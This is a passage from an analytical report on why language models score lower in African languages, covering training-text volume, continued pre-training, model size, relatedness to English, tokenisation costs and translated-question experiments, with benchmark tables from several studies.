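The simplest check is to rank languages by amount of text, rank them again by score, and see how well the two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this. If *d* is the difference between a language's two ranks and *n* is the number of languages,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

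Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores in 14 African languages with the amount of text each language has in FineWeb2. The correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili, which has the most text of the 14, had the best scores, and Wolof had some of the weakest. They rightly urge caution because 14 languages is a small sample. The true correlation for translation could lie anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.87.

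The token counts and Belebele scores that Yu and colleagues published allow a larger check. A language's token count and the score of Google's open Gemma 3 12B in that language have a correlation of 0.88 across 20 languages, excluding dialects of Arabic. Afrikaans ranks first and Swahili second on both measures, and Luganda, Lingala and Wolof are the bottom three on both.

The amount of text doesn't explain every difference between languages. Yoruba and Shona have almost the same amount, but Gemma 3 12B scored 21 points higher on reading comprehension in Shona. Malagasy and Igbo also have about the same amount, and the model scored 23 points higher in Malagasy. Azime and colleagues also found low translation scores for Yoruba, which they attribute to known faults in the FLORES sentences that Belebele also uses. Amharic scored well on topic classification but badly on translation, and they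 suspect its script is the reason.

GPT-4o's 2024 reading scores in the eleven languages have a correlation of only 0.55 with the token counts, or 0.23 without Afrikaans and Bambara. The amount of text accounts for the best language, Afrikaans, and the worst, Bambara, but explains little of the order of the other nine. This is partly due to chance, since several of those scores are within the margin of error of one another. Sepedi's score is harder to explain by chance. GPT-4o scored 39 points higher in Sepedi than in Bambara, although the two have about equally little text. Unlike Bambara, Sepedi has close relatives with more text.

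Adebara and colleagues argue for the same link in their study of Sahara, a benchmark they built from 30 public datasets for 16 tasks. They tested 13 models on up to 600 questions per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 38.9, followed by GPT-4o with 36.9. Models translated into English better than out of it, which Adebara and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of English data. That is plausible, because writing a language takes more practice than understanding its gist. However, they judge how much data a language has largely by its public datasets, and models learn most of what they know of a language from plain text.

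A correlation between the amount of text in a language and a model's scores doesn't show that the text causes the scores. Languages with more text on the web also tend to have more speakers, schoolbooks and translators, and their test questions may be better translated. To measure the effect of text, researchers have to add more of it while keeping everything else the same.

### Adding text to a trained model

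Yu and colleagues built the AfriqueLLM family of models by continuing to pre-train existing open models, mostly on text in African languages. The training text contained about 25 billion tokens, most of it in 20 African languages. To keep Afrikaans and Swahili from dominating, the team used at most about a billion tokens of any one language and repeated the text of smaller languages up to five times. They included a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to preserve the models' ability in those languages. They also added computer code, mathematics, and 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 of the African languages.

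The table shows the effect on reading comprehension. It includes Lugha-Llama, a slightly older model that a Princeton team made in the same way from Llama 3.1 8B. According to the paper *Lugha-Llama*, the team used WURA, which covers sixteen African languages. The team did not use the code, mathematics or translated text.

| % correct on Belebele, five-shot, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B → AfriqueLlama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B → Lugha-Llama 8B | Gemma 3 12B → AfriqueGemma 12B | Qwen 3 14B → AfriqueQwen 14B |
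|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.6 → 79.3 | 87.6 → 84.5 | 92.5 → 89.2 | 94.6 → 93.4 |
| Afrikaans | 78.0 → 71.3 | 78.0 → 79.2 | 90.7 → 86.3 | 90.8 → 91.0 |
| Amharic | 35.6 → 54.6 | 35.6 → 47.4 | 77.0 → 74.7 | 55.4 → 82.3 |
| Shona | 36.5 → 50.3 | 36.5 → 47.0 | 71.0 → 69.5 | 43.9 → 73.6 |
| Zulu | 34.9 → 48.2 | 34.9 → 43.8 | 68.5 → 66.9 | 45.4 → 72.6 |
| Xhosa | 34.4 → 48.6 | 34.4 → 42.8 | 67.8 → 66.1 | 44.2 → 72.5 |
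| Sesotho | 31.4 → 47.4 | 31.4 → 40.4 | 64.9 → 67.8 | 43.7 → 73.8 |
| Igbo | 38.8 → 41.5 | 38.8 → 42.1 | 55.8 → 55.9 | 39.3 → 62.7 |
| Setswana | 33.6 → 48.0 | 33.6 → 39.2 | 55.7 → 65.1 | 41.3 → 69.1 |
| Mean of the 8 African languages | 40.4 → 51.2 | 40.4 → 47.7 | 68.9 → 69.0 | 50.5 → 74.7 |
| Gap with English (points) | 47.2 → 28.1 | 47.2 → 36.8 | 23.6 → 20.2 | 44.1 → 18.7 |
| Wolof (no Wolof text added) | 29.6 → 27.1 | 29.6 → 27.9 | 32.4 → 28.9 | 33.8 → 32.9 |

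The Qwen result is the most impressive. Before the training, the model could barely read Zulu, Xhosa or Sesotho. It gained between 27 and 30 points in each and lost about one point in English. Its gap with English is now narrower than GPT-4 Turbo's was over the same eight languages in 2024, and 3 points wider than GPT-4o's, although those two models were given no worked examples. The training took about 31 hours on 64 powerful chips, which many universities and companies could afford.

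Llama's gap also shrank, from 47.2 to 28.1 points, but more than 8 of those 19 points came from the model getting worse at English, which would not be progress for a hospital that needs both languages. Lugha-Llama gained less than AfriqueLlama in African languages but also lost less in English.

Gemma 3 12B gained almost nothing except in Setswana (9 points) and Sesotho (3 points), and its scores fell slightly in English and Afrikaans. It had started 18 points ahead of Qwen 3 14B in the African languages. The most likely reason for the small gains is that Google had already trained it on much of the text that Yu and colleagues used. Setswana has the least text of the eight languages, and a model trained on little Setswana text would have the most to gain.

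Wolof was not among the languages in the added text, and none of the four models improved in it. A general effect, such as more practice with multiple-choice questions, is therefore unlikely to explain the gains in other languages. Yu and colleagues also ran a more direct test with two versions of Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5 4B. They trained both on text in the same 20 languages, and one also on text in 30 more. The extra text raised the reading score in Wolof from 31.1% to 44.4%, in Lingala from 35.2% to 55.7%, and in Luganda from 44.0% to 54.6%. The average for the original 20 languages did not change.

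The training text came to only 18 million tokens for Wolof, 24 million for Lingala and 42 million for Luganda. Bambara, Tsonga and Sepedi were also among the 30 new languages. Belebele includes all three, but the published results cover only Lingala, Luganda and Wolof. Bambara has about half as much text as Wolof, so a reasonable guess is that its gain would be somewhat smaller than 13 points, which would still leave the model with poor reading comprehension in Bambara.

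Training on more text in a language does not always increase a model's knowledge. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on plain web text alone, its translation improved, but its average on AfriMMLU, the translated knowledge exam, fell from 48.2% to 46.7%. When they also included code, mathematics and translated text, the average was 48.5%, about the same as before training. AfriqueQwen 14B learned more, but its gap with English narrowed much more in reading than in knowledge. In Zulu, the reading gap fell from 49.2 to 20.8 points and the exam gap from 43.8 to 30.2. Web text in small languages covers few subjects, and the translated material included only 31 million tokens about health, spread over 17 languages. Nobody has published medical exam scores for these models, but the knowledge exam results suggest that medical scores would improve less than reading scores did.

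People who try these models may also be disappointed because some were not trained to follow instructions. Lugha-Llama got 84.5% in English when Yu and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, but in the figures that Azime and colleagues report, it got 22.4% in English and 23.0% in African languages, slightly below chance. Grimbly had to leave it out of his analysis for the same reason. Its makers trained it to continue text, so without examples it probably fails to reply with a letter. The AfriqueLLM models have not been fine-tuned on instructions either, and good instruction data in African languages is scarce.

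### Models trained from scratch in Africa

Adapting an existing model is cheaper than building one, but some African companies have trained their own from scratch. Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM* describes a small model that the company trained on 1.9 billion tokens in Hausa, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Like Lugha-Llama, the model scored too low for Grimbly to use. A model trained on so little text, in any language, has had few chances to learn facts or how to take a test.

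More recently, in autumn 2026, the South African startup Vambo AI released MORENA, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. It covers English, French and 12 African languages, including Afrikaans, Igbo, Setswana, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu. Udinmwen (2026), in *Africa's AI moment has arrived*, reports that it beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba despite being eight times smaller.

That claim rests on a measure called bits per byte, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model assigns each token a probability *p* before seeing it, and the token then counts for −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight counts for 3 bits. The score is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. Most Latin letters take one byte. According to the Taiwanese news report *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), MORENA scored 1.408,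 better than the 25 other models in the comparison. At that rate, a thousand letters of Zulu would compress to about 176 bytes.

葉 reports that the computing cost only about $40,000, that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted the same text less well despite using about 11 times as much computation, and that MORENA did better than Lugha-Llama in 8 of the 12 languages. Good text prediction is what developers of phone keyboards and spelling checkers want.

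A low bits-per-byte score is weak evidence that a model can answer questions. A model can earn one by learning Zulu spelling, grammar and common phrases without knowing which vitamin helps blood to clot. A model also scores better if it has read text similar to the test text, and one trained only on 14 languages has an advantage over one trained on more than a hundred. The Gemma model that MORENA beat got 68.5% on Belebele in Zulu, if it was the Gemma 3 model of that size. The reports on MORENA give no reading or medical score to compare with that. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning the model before use, which is sensible for a model this small.

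The Pretoria lab is also training models, focusing on 40 languages from its collection. Its experiments test, among other things, how much to raise the share of the smaller languages so that Afrikaans and Swahili don't dominate.

### Bigger models and developers' choices

If models lack training text in African languages, making them bigger should help little. Grimbly tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at several sizes on AfriMMLU. From the 1.5-billion-parameter version to the 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% on average in the African languages, so the gap widened from 25 to 43 percentage points. A larger model can store more of its training text, but it can't learn Zulu words that are missing from that text.

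Larger models do score higher when they have been trained on enough text in the language. On the same exam, with five worked examples and eleven of the languages, Yu and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 averaged 33.9% with 4 billion parameters, 48.8% with 12 billion and 55.5% with 27 billion. Gemma 3 thus gained 22 points from a roughly sevenfold increase in size, while Qwen2.5 gained 9 points from a 21-fold increase. The comparison is rough because Google has not published how much Zulu or Amharic text each version was trained on, but it suggests that increasing either size or training text helps less without the other.

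Models of similar age and size differ widely, which is the strongest objection to blaming the shortage of text on the web. Alibaba, Google and Meta can all download the same pages, but on medical questions the gap between English and Zulu ranged from 6 points for one model to 51 for another. In Zulu reading, Google's unmodified Gemma 3 12B scored 23 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Yu and colleagues raised Qwen 3 above Gemma 3 by training it on 350 million tokens of Zulu, most or all of which was already on the web. Enough Zulu text therefore existed for a model to reach 73% on the reading test, and Alibaba had either left it out of Qwen 3's training or used too little for the model to learn much from it.

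All the Zulu text that Yu and colleagues counted would make up 0.035% of a trillion tokens of ordinary training text. In their own mix, counting repeats, Zulu made up about 4%, more than a hundred times as much. To raise Zulu's share in a new model, a developer would have to include less English, code or text in another language, or pay for more training. A small model can get much worse at English as a result, as Llama did when it lost 8 points, though Qwen 3 14B lost very little.

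A shortage of existing text need not limit models permanently. Yoruba has only about 258 million tokens in the three collections, yet Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on a translated knowledge exam. Anthropic has not said how it achieved this. It may have had more Yoruba text than the open collections hold, or it may have made some by machine translation, as Yu and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Making text this way requires a model that already writes the language well. That is now feasible for Zulu and Yoruba, but no published result suggests that any model writes good Bambara.

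## Relatedness to English, script and tokenisation

Languages differ in more than the amount of text they have online. Afrikaans is closely related to English, Amharic has its own script, and Zulu can express in one word what takes several in English. The evidence suggests that closeness to English matters little once a language has billions of tokens of text, and may matter more when it has very few. Script and spelling clearly change how many tokens a text takes, but this probably does little to lower a model's accuracy.

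### Why Afrikaans cannot settle the question

Of the eleven African languages, Afrikaans is the closest to English and has by far the most text. Alhanai and colleagues give both facts as likely reasons for its high scores but do not separate their effects. To do that, researchers would need languages with only one of these advantages, such as a language far from English with plenty of text, or a close relative of English with hardly any.

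Swahili is a Bantu language like Zulu, but it has more text, with 2.9 billion tokens in the collections that Yu and colleagues counted. That is a little over half as many as Afrikaans has. On Belebele, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored less than 5 points lower in Swahili than in Afrikaans, but 22 points lower in Zulu. Swahili's smaller amount of text may explain some of its gap with Afrikaans. Results in Chinese and Japanese also suggest that models lose fewer points in languages unrelated to English when more text is available. Both languages have far more text than any African language, and on *HealMed*'s medical questions, models lost far fewer points in them than in Swahili or Zulu.

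Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that takes most of its vocabulary from English, would be the obvious test of whether closeness to English helps a language with little text, but Belebele omits it because FLORES-200 does. BLOOMZ's results in Afrikaans offer a rough substitute. The tokeniser BLOOMZ shares with its parent model, BLOOM, needs more tokens per word for Afrikaans than for Swahili, Yoruba or Igbo, the reverse of the ten other tokenisers in a 2026 comparison. This suggests that BLOOM learned from very little Afrikaans. BLOOMZ scored hardly better in reading comprehension in Afrikaans than in Zulu, so closeness to English did not help it much. However, BLOOMZ is a small, weak model, and a stronger one might have benefited more.

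Microsoft's Phi 3 Mini, a small model, probably benefited from the similarity between Afrikaans and English. It scored 52.6% in Afrikaans and no more than 34.3% in any of the other ten languages. Fine-tuning on English questions also raised the larger Llama 3's reading score in Afrikaans from 84.8% to 90.1%, but left its Zulu score almost unchanged. Dutch could also help with Afrikaans, which grew out of it and has far less text.

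Gemma 3 12B read Shona far better than Yoruba, and Malagasy far better than Igbo, although the languages in each pair have nearly equal amounts of text. Shona and Malagasy are no closer to English than the other two, so something else must explain the gaps. Yoruba and Igbo both use dotted letters and tone marks that people often leave out online, so their web text may prepare a model less well for the carefully spelled passages in the test.

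A proper study would cover many more languages, perhaps most of Belebele's 122 variants, and jointly estimate the effects of the amount of text and distance from English. It would also need several models, because developers train on different languages.

### Languages that move together

Alhanai and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlations between the scores in each pair of languages across models and tests. The table gives some of the results.

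| Pair of languages | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Zulu and Shona | 0.96 |
| Sepedi and Sesotho | 0.96 |
| Zulu and Xhosa | 0.94 |
| Zulu and Igbo | 0.90 |
| English and Afrikaans | 0.84 |
| Zulu and Amharic | 0.82 |
| Bambara and Amharic | 0.65 |
| English and Zulu | 0.48 |
| English and Bambara | 0.32 |
| English and Amharic | 0.30 |

The seven Bantu languages correlate with one another at 0.86 to 0.96, and Igbo correlates with them at 0.84 to 0.90. Amharic and Bambara correlate less strongly with the other languages. The pattern seems to follow how closely the languages are related, and Alhanai and colleagues suggest that grammar, data quality and, for Amharic, script all contribute to it.

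But part of the pattern probably has nothing to do with language. All nine models were close to guessing in Bambara, so their order there is mostly luck, yet Bambara still correlates with Amharic at 0.65. This is probably because guessing scores higher on Winogrande than on the other tests, whatever the language, and the correlation pools all the tests. Any two languages that most models can't read will therefore appear correlated.

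### Training in one language, testing in another

Fine-tuning tests more directly whether related languages help one another. Alhanai and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama 3 in one African language at a time and tested it in the other ten, for a total of 110 language pairs. They trained on two sets of questions, Winogrande and MMLU's college medicine section, and used four tests. The average gain was 2.9 when the training and test languages differed and 5.6 when they were the same.

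The paper prints both figures with percent signs, but they are percentage points. Its largest gain from training on one language and testing on another was 21.1 points. Training on Setswana raised the score for clinical knowledge in Sepedi from 37.0% to 58.1%, a relative increase of 57%. Training on Sepedi itself gave a only slightly higher score, 58.6%.

The clinical knowledge results are more informative than the average of 2.9, because that average includes Winogrande, on which the model stayed near chance in most languages regardless of its training data. The table averages the clinical knowledge results over the seven Bantu languages, where the model started at 39.3%.

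| Language of the 200 college medicine training questions | Average gain on clinical knowledge in the Bantu languages (points) |
|---|---|
| The test language itself | 17.9 |
| Another Bantu language | 11.7 |
| Amharic | 9.1 |
| Igbo | 8.0 |
| Afrikaans | 7.4 |
| Bambara | 4.5 |
| English | 1.5 |

Another Bantu language helped Zulu most, but it added only about 4 points more than the average of the four unrelated or distantly related African languages. Amharic, which belongs to a different language family and uses a different script, gave more than three quarters of the gain from the Bantu language. Much of the transfer therefore can't come from shared words or grammar. Perhaps the model learned to work out answers to questions it only half understood, which practice in English would not teach it.

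Training on the most closely related language didn't always help most. Zulu speakers can follow a good deal of Xhosa, yet training on Xhosa took the model to 49.6% in Zulu, no better than training on Tsonga (50.3%). The three Sotho-Tswana languages (Sepedi, Sesotho and Setswana) gained more from one another, about 15 points on average. Setswana medical questions look like a good substitute for a developer who has none in Sepedi. But these gains were for a model that could hardly read any of the languages, and one that already reads Zulu well would have less to gain.

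### How a tokeniser splits text

A model never sees letters or words as such. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding, or a close variant of it:

1. Start with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text.
2. Take a large sample of text and count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
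3. Add the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and join that pair wherever it occurs in the sample.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which is about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.

When a tokeniser is built from a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e", and soon common words such as "the" and "hospital" are single tokens. Zulu words are rare in the sample, so few become single tokens, and the tokeniser has to build the rest from short pieces. Amharic is at a further disadvantage because a Ge'ez character, which usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together, takes three bytes, while a plain Latin letter takes one. If the tokeniser has merged none of these bytes, a four-character Amharic word takes 12 tokens. The vocabulary is fixed before pre-training begins, so users can't improve it.

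*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured the result for 11 tokenisers and 20 African languages. Most of the figures come from the FLORES sentences, which have the same meaning in every language. The table gives the average number of tokens per word.

| Tokens per word | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
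| Afrikaans | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Sesotho | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 2.09 | 1.88 |
| Igbo | 2.59 | 1.73 | 2.53 | 2.14 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| Bambara | 3.07 | 2.41 | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| Shona | 3.33 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 2.91 | 3.35 | 2.92 |
| Xhosa | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.39 | 3.07 | 3.45 | 3.14 |
| Zulu | 3.58 | 2.75 | 3.53 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 3.18 |
| Amharic | 11.92 | 8.97 | 11.91 | 3.74 | 6.45 | 3.04 |

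Every African language took more tokens per word than English with every tokeniser. The English figure barely changes between tokenisers, while the Amharic figure ranges from 3.04 to 11.92. Amharic's Ge'ez script therefore needs many tokens only when developers include few tokens for it in the vocabulary. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text, and the number of tokens per Amharic word fell by more than two thirds. A large vocabulary does not guarantee a low count, since Aya Expanse's tokeniser has 255,000 tokens, almost as many as Gemma 4's, but needs 9.84 per Amharic word.

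The effect of script on tokenisation is clearest in N'Ko, an alphabet made for Bambara and its close relatives. GPT-5's tokeniser needs 2.41 tokens per word for Bambara in Latin letters and 10.87 for text in N'Ko. FLORES treats Bambara and N'Ko as separate languages, but they are similar enough for the script to explain nearly all of that difference.

### Long words in Zulu and Xhosa

The Xhosa word *ndiyafunda* means "I am studying". It joins *ndi-* (I), *-ya-* (a marker of the present tense) and *-funda* (study). To store such words whole, a tokeniser's vocabulary would need a separate entry for each combination of person, tense and verb, and most combinations are too rare to be included. The tokeniser may also split a word in the wrong place, such as the middle of *funda*, so that the same verb is represented by different tokens after different prefixes.

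Tokens per word is a poor measure for comparing languages like Zulu with English, because a Zulu text has fewer words than its English original. If 100 words of English become 70 words of Zulu, GPT-5's tokeniser produces 122 tokens for the English and 193 for the Zulu, or 1.6 times as many. Somide's tokens-per-word ratio is 2.3, and the paper's cost estimates use it as if both texts had the same number of words. Somide acknowledges that the measure inflates the figures for such languages.

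For the Sotho-Tswana languages the error is in the opposite direction, because they write many of the same grammatical markers as separate words. "Avoided" is *o ile a phema* in one of the Sepedi sentences from Alhanai and colleagues, where Zulu would need only one word. In the two Sepedi examples that their raters found acceptable, 35 English words became 68. If Sesotho has a similar increase in word count, it takes about 2.7 times as many tokens as English, although Somide's per-word ratio is only 1.4. Two sentences are far too few for a reliable figure, but Sesotho probably doesn't need many fewer tokens than Zulu, and may need more. Somide attributes Sesotho's low ratio to simpler word structure, but the convention of writing markers as separate words seems a better explanation.

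Linguists are also unsure what counts as a word. In *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked up the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. The Xhosa and Swahili teams kept long verbs whole, while the Kinyarwanda team split words into their parts, even though all three are Bantu languages. Researchers would do better to publish the token count for the whole text, which avoids this problem.

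### Cost and length

Text that is split into more tokens costs more and takes longer to process. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues reported that the same text could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues showed across 22 languages that users therefore paid different amounts for the same service. Newer tokenisers have narrowed the differences but not removed them.

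At the June 2026 prices Somide used, sending GPT-5 a thousand words and getting a thousand back costs about 1.5 cents in English and 11 cents in Amharic. The Amharic answer also takes about seven times as long to generate. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and a limit of 128,000 holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. With Gemma 4's tokeniser, it would hold about 42,000 Amharic words. These differences would matter to a clinic that gives a model long treatment guidelines to consult.

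Doubling the number of tokens in a training text roughly doubles the computation needed to train on it, because developers cut the text into pieces of a fixed length. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Token Tax* that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training. This is too high, because computation grows with the square of the length when a model reads one longer passage, not when it reads more passages of the same length.

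### Does tokenisation lower accuracy?

Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with scores on AfriMMLU, the translated knowledge exam, for ten models and five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, scores were lower in languages with more tokens per word. Twelve remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in those, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 points. Somide, using GPT-4o's average scores on three AfroBench tests in 15 languages, found almost no link (correlation 0.04).

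The two results differ largely because they include different languages. Lundin and colleagues say their comparisons cover 16 African languages, but their reported statistics fit 17 languages. Their fitted lines are also too steep to include Amharic, which has about 12 tokens per word. At that value, the line for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics would predict a score far below zero. The most likely explanation is that they left out Amharic and included English and French.

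Including English and French could by itself produce the link between more tokens per word and lower scores. Across the 14 African languages in Somide's comparison that use Latin letters, the correlation between GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores and tokens per word is slightly positive, at 0.16. Adding English and French, with the scores that Lundin and colleagues report, changes it to −0.28. English and French have few tokens per word and high scores, but they also have far more training text than the African languages. Lundin and colleagues warn that their measure is confounded with the amount of training text and that they do not separate the two.

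Scores in individual languages fit the amount of available text better than the number of tokens per word. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, a Wolof word averages 1.85 tokens and a Zulu word 2.75, yet GPT-4o scored 34.8% on AfriMMLU in Wolof and 68.0% in Zulu. In Amharic, which has by far the most tokens per word, it scored 56.8%.

OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is another partial test of whether long token sequences had been lowering Amharic scores. If they had, languages with similar reductions in token count should have improved by similar amounts.

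| From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | Fall in tokens per word | Gain on Belebele (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 33% | 6.9 |
| Amharic | 25% | 16.7 |
| Zulu | 23% | 3.8 |
| Bambara | 21% | 0.4 |

They did not, so the new tokeniser is unlikely to be the main reason for the jump in Amharic. More Amharic training text would explain it at least as well, although OpenAI has not said what it added.

The gap with English can also narrow substantially without a new tokeniser. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 split text in the same way. On AfriMMLU, V3's average in the African languages was 34.4 points below its English score, while the gap was 22.9 points for R1, which reasons in writing before it answers.

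Tokenisation may still affect performance. Lundin and colleagues cite experiments on European languages by Ali and colleagues (2024), in which the choice of tokeniser affected model performance. Somide cites Ndomba and colleagues (2025), who found that tokenisers built for one African language can outperform multilingual ones. A vocabulary that splits Xhosa verbs into their meaningful parts could plausibly help a model learn more from the little Xhosa text available. To measure this effect, a developer would have to train two models on identical text with different tokenisers and compare their scores in Zulu, Xhosa and Amharic.

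## Missing knowledge or failure to understand the question

Suppose a model answers a question about blood clotting with vitamin K in English but vitamin C in Xhosa. The model has learned the fact, so the error arose between the Xhosa question and the answer. The model may have misinterpreted the question, interpreted it correctly but failed to connect the Xhosa words with a fact learned from English text, or retrieved the fact but failed to express it. Training on more Xhosa text would help with misinterpretation, and translating the question first might too. A model that interprets the question correctly but can't retrieve the fact may need training that links Xhosa wording to what it has already learned.

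Failure to express the answer has little effect on multiple-choice scores, except when a weak model replies in the wrong format. But it matters a great deal in written answers, such as the Zulu ones in *HealMed* that used wrong medical terms. Missing knowledge and failure to understand the question are harder to tell apart on multiple-choice tests, because both lead the model to choose a wrong answer.

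### Predicting exam scores from reading scores

Belebele mostly tests reading comprehension, while a medical exam also requires recall. If models often failed to recall in Zulu what they know in English, their scores should drop more from English to Zulu on the exam than on Belebele. But in 2024, GPT-4o's score dropped less on clinical knowledge (10.2 points) than on Belebele (16.2 points).

The two tests differ in ways that could produce this result. Alhanai and colleagues put five worked examples in the medical prompts and none in the reading prompts, but this probably had little effect. In *AfroBench*, five examples raised GPT-4o's reading scores by about 3 points, and in *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) found that examples did not help GPT-4o on AfriMMLU, the translated knowledge exam they built. GPT-4o also had more to lose in reading, where it scored 95.9% in English,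 than in clinical knowledge, where it scored 89.8%. But it lost a larger share of its score in reading too (17% against 11%), and because 95.9% is close to the maximum, a harder reading test might have shown an even larger loss.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the 6-point difference between the two losses could be due to chance or translation. With 265 clinical questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.7 points. When the team replaced the human Zulu translations with Google's, the difference almost disappeared, with the reading loss falling to 9.9 points and the clinical loss to 9.4.

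A comparison across all eleven languages is sturdier. Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the questions in a language, does as well on those as it would in English, and guesses at the rest. Then

score = *u* × English score + (1 − *u*) × 25.

GPT-4o's reading scores in Zulu and English give *u* = (79.7 − 25) / (95.9 − 25), or 77%. If it also understood 77% of the clinical questions and had no trouble recalling what it knew, it should have scored 75.0% on them, but it scored 79.6%.

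| GPT-4o, 2024 | Share understood, from Belebele (%) | Predicted clinical knowledge score (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 98 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| Xhosa | 82 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Shona | 79 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| Sesotho | 78 | 75.3 | 69.4 |
| Zulu | 77 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| Amharic | 75 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| Sepedi | 74 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Setswana | 73 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Tsonga | 73 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
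| Igbo | 65 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
| Bambara | 19 | 37.2 | 40.0 |
| Mean of the 11 languages | 72 | 71.7 | 70.6 |

The average prediction is only a point too high. The largest errors are in Tsonga and Sesotho, probably because of problems with the professional translations. The same calculation works about as well for other models. It predicts an average of 62.1% for GPT-4 Turbo (actual score 60.7%), 37.5% for Aya 101 (36.1%), and 38.3% for Llama 3 70B (40.6%).

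Poor understanding is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the drop in these models' medical exam scores. This doesn't prove that poor understanding was the only cause, because the calculation assumes that clinical questions are as hard to understand as Belebele passages. Clinical questions are much shorter, which should make them easier, but their vocabulary is rarer. If they are easier overall, some of the drop must come from failure to recall medical knowledge.

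### Where the prediction fails

AfriqueQwen 14B, the Qwen model that Yu and colleagues trained further on African text, is an exception to this pattern. It read Zulu well enough for *u* to be 70%. Even if it had scored 100% on AfriMMLU in English, failure to understand the questions should have lowered its score by no more than 23 points in Zulu, but it scored 30 points lower in Zulu than in English. Before the extra training, the gap was 44 points, about as much as expected from its poor reading.

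GPT-4o's AfriMMLU results by subject suggest one reason why knowledge can lag behind reading. Adelani and colleagues give the averages over 16 African languages.

| GPT-4o on AfriMMLU, August 2024, % correct | English | Mean of 16 African languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 88.0 | 75.1 | 12.9 |
| Global facts | 67.0 | 48.0 | 19.0 |
| International law | 90.0 | 66.9 | 23.1 |
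| High school geography | 93.0 | 55.6 | 37.4 |
| High school microeconomics | 98.0 | 54.3 | 43.7 |

If a model simply understood fewer sentences, it would lose roughly the same share of its score in every subject. Elementary mathematics has less to read because its answer options are mostly numbers, while microeconomics depends on exact terms. Adelani and colleagues point out that African schools teach many of these subjects only in English or French. A translator may have to invent a Zulu phrase for a concept such as price elasticity. A model, or even a Zulu-speaking economist, can understand every word of the phrase without recognising the concept. This failure falls somewhere between failing to understand the question and failing to retrieve the knowledge. Medical terms probably cause the same failure.

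Each subject has only 100 questions, so the order of subjects with similar gaps means little, but the 31-point difference between mathematics and microeconomics is far too large to be due to chance.

Arithmetic word problems need no outside facts, so poor recall can't explain why a model does worse on them in African languages. In *IrokoBench*, GPT-4o solved 84.0% of them in English and 52.6% on average in the African languages, a wider gap than on the knowledge exam as a whole. However, the model had to write out its working and produce a number, so the gap may reflect weaker reasoning in these languages as well as poor understanding.

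### Translating the question into English first

If a model knows the answer in English, the obvious remedy is to machine-translate the question into English first. Adelani and colleagues tested this on *IrokoBench* with the translation model NLLB-200. The table gives AfriMMLU scores for questions in each African language and for NLLB's English translations of them.

| % correct on AfriMMLU, direct → translated | Gemma 2 27B (open, 2024) | Llama 3.1 70B (open, 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
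|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 75.6 | 76.4 | 87.4 |
| French | 66.4 → 62.4 | 69.4 → 67.4 | 83.2 → 76.4 |
| Swahili | 56.0 → 59.8 | 55.8 → 63.0 | 77.4 → 67.4 |
| Zulu | 42.2 → 51.6 | 40.4 → 52.8 | 68.2 → 57.4 |
| Xhosa | 42.0 → 55.2 | 34.2 → 55.4 | 70.2 → 62.2 |
| Amharic | 40.6 → 57.6 | 41.6 → 55.6 | 59.8 → 62.8 |
| Ewe | 32.4 → 40.4 | 32.2 → 44.8 | 33.6 → 43.8 |
| Wolof | 30.4 → 31.2 | 31.6 → 32.8 | 37.8 → 32.0 |
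| Mean of 16 African languages | 39.9 → 48.8 | 39.4 → 51.3 | 60.0 → 54.1 |

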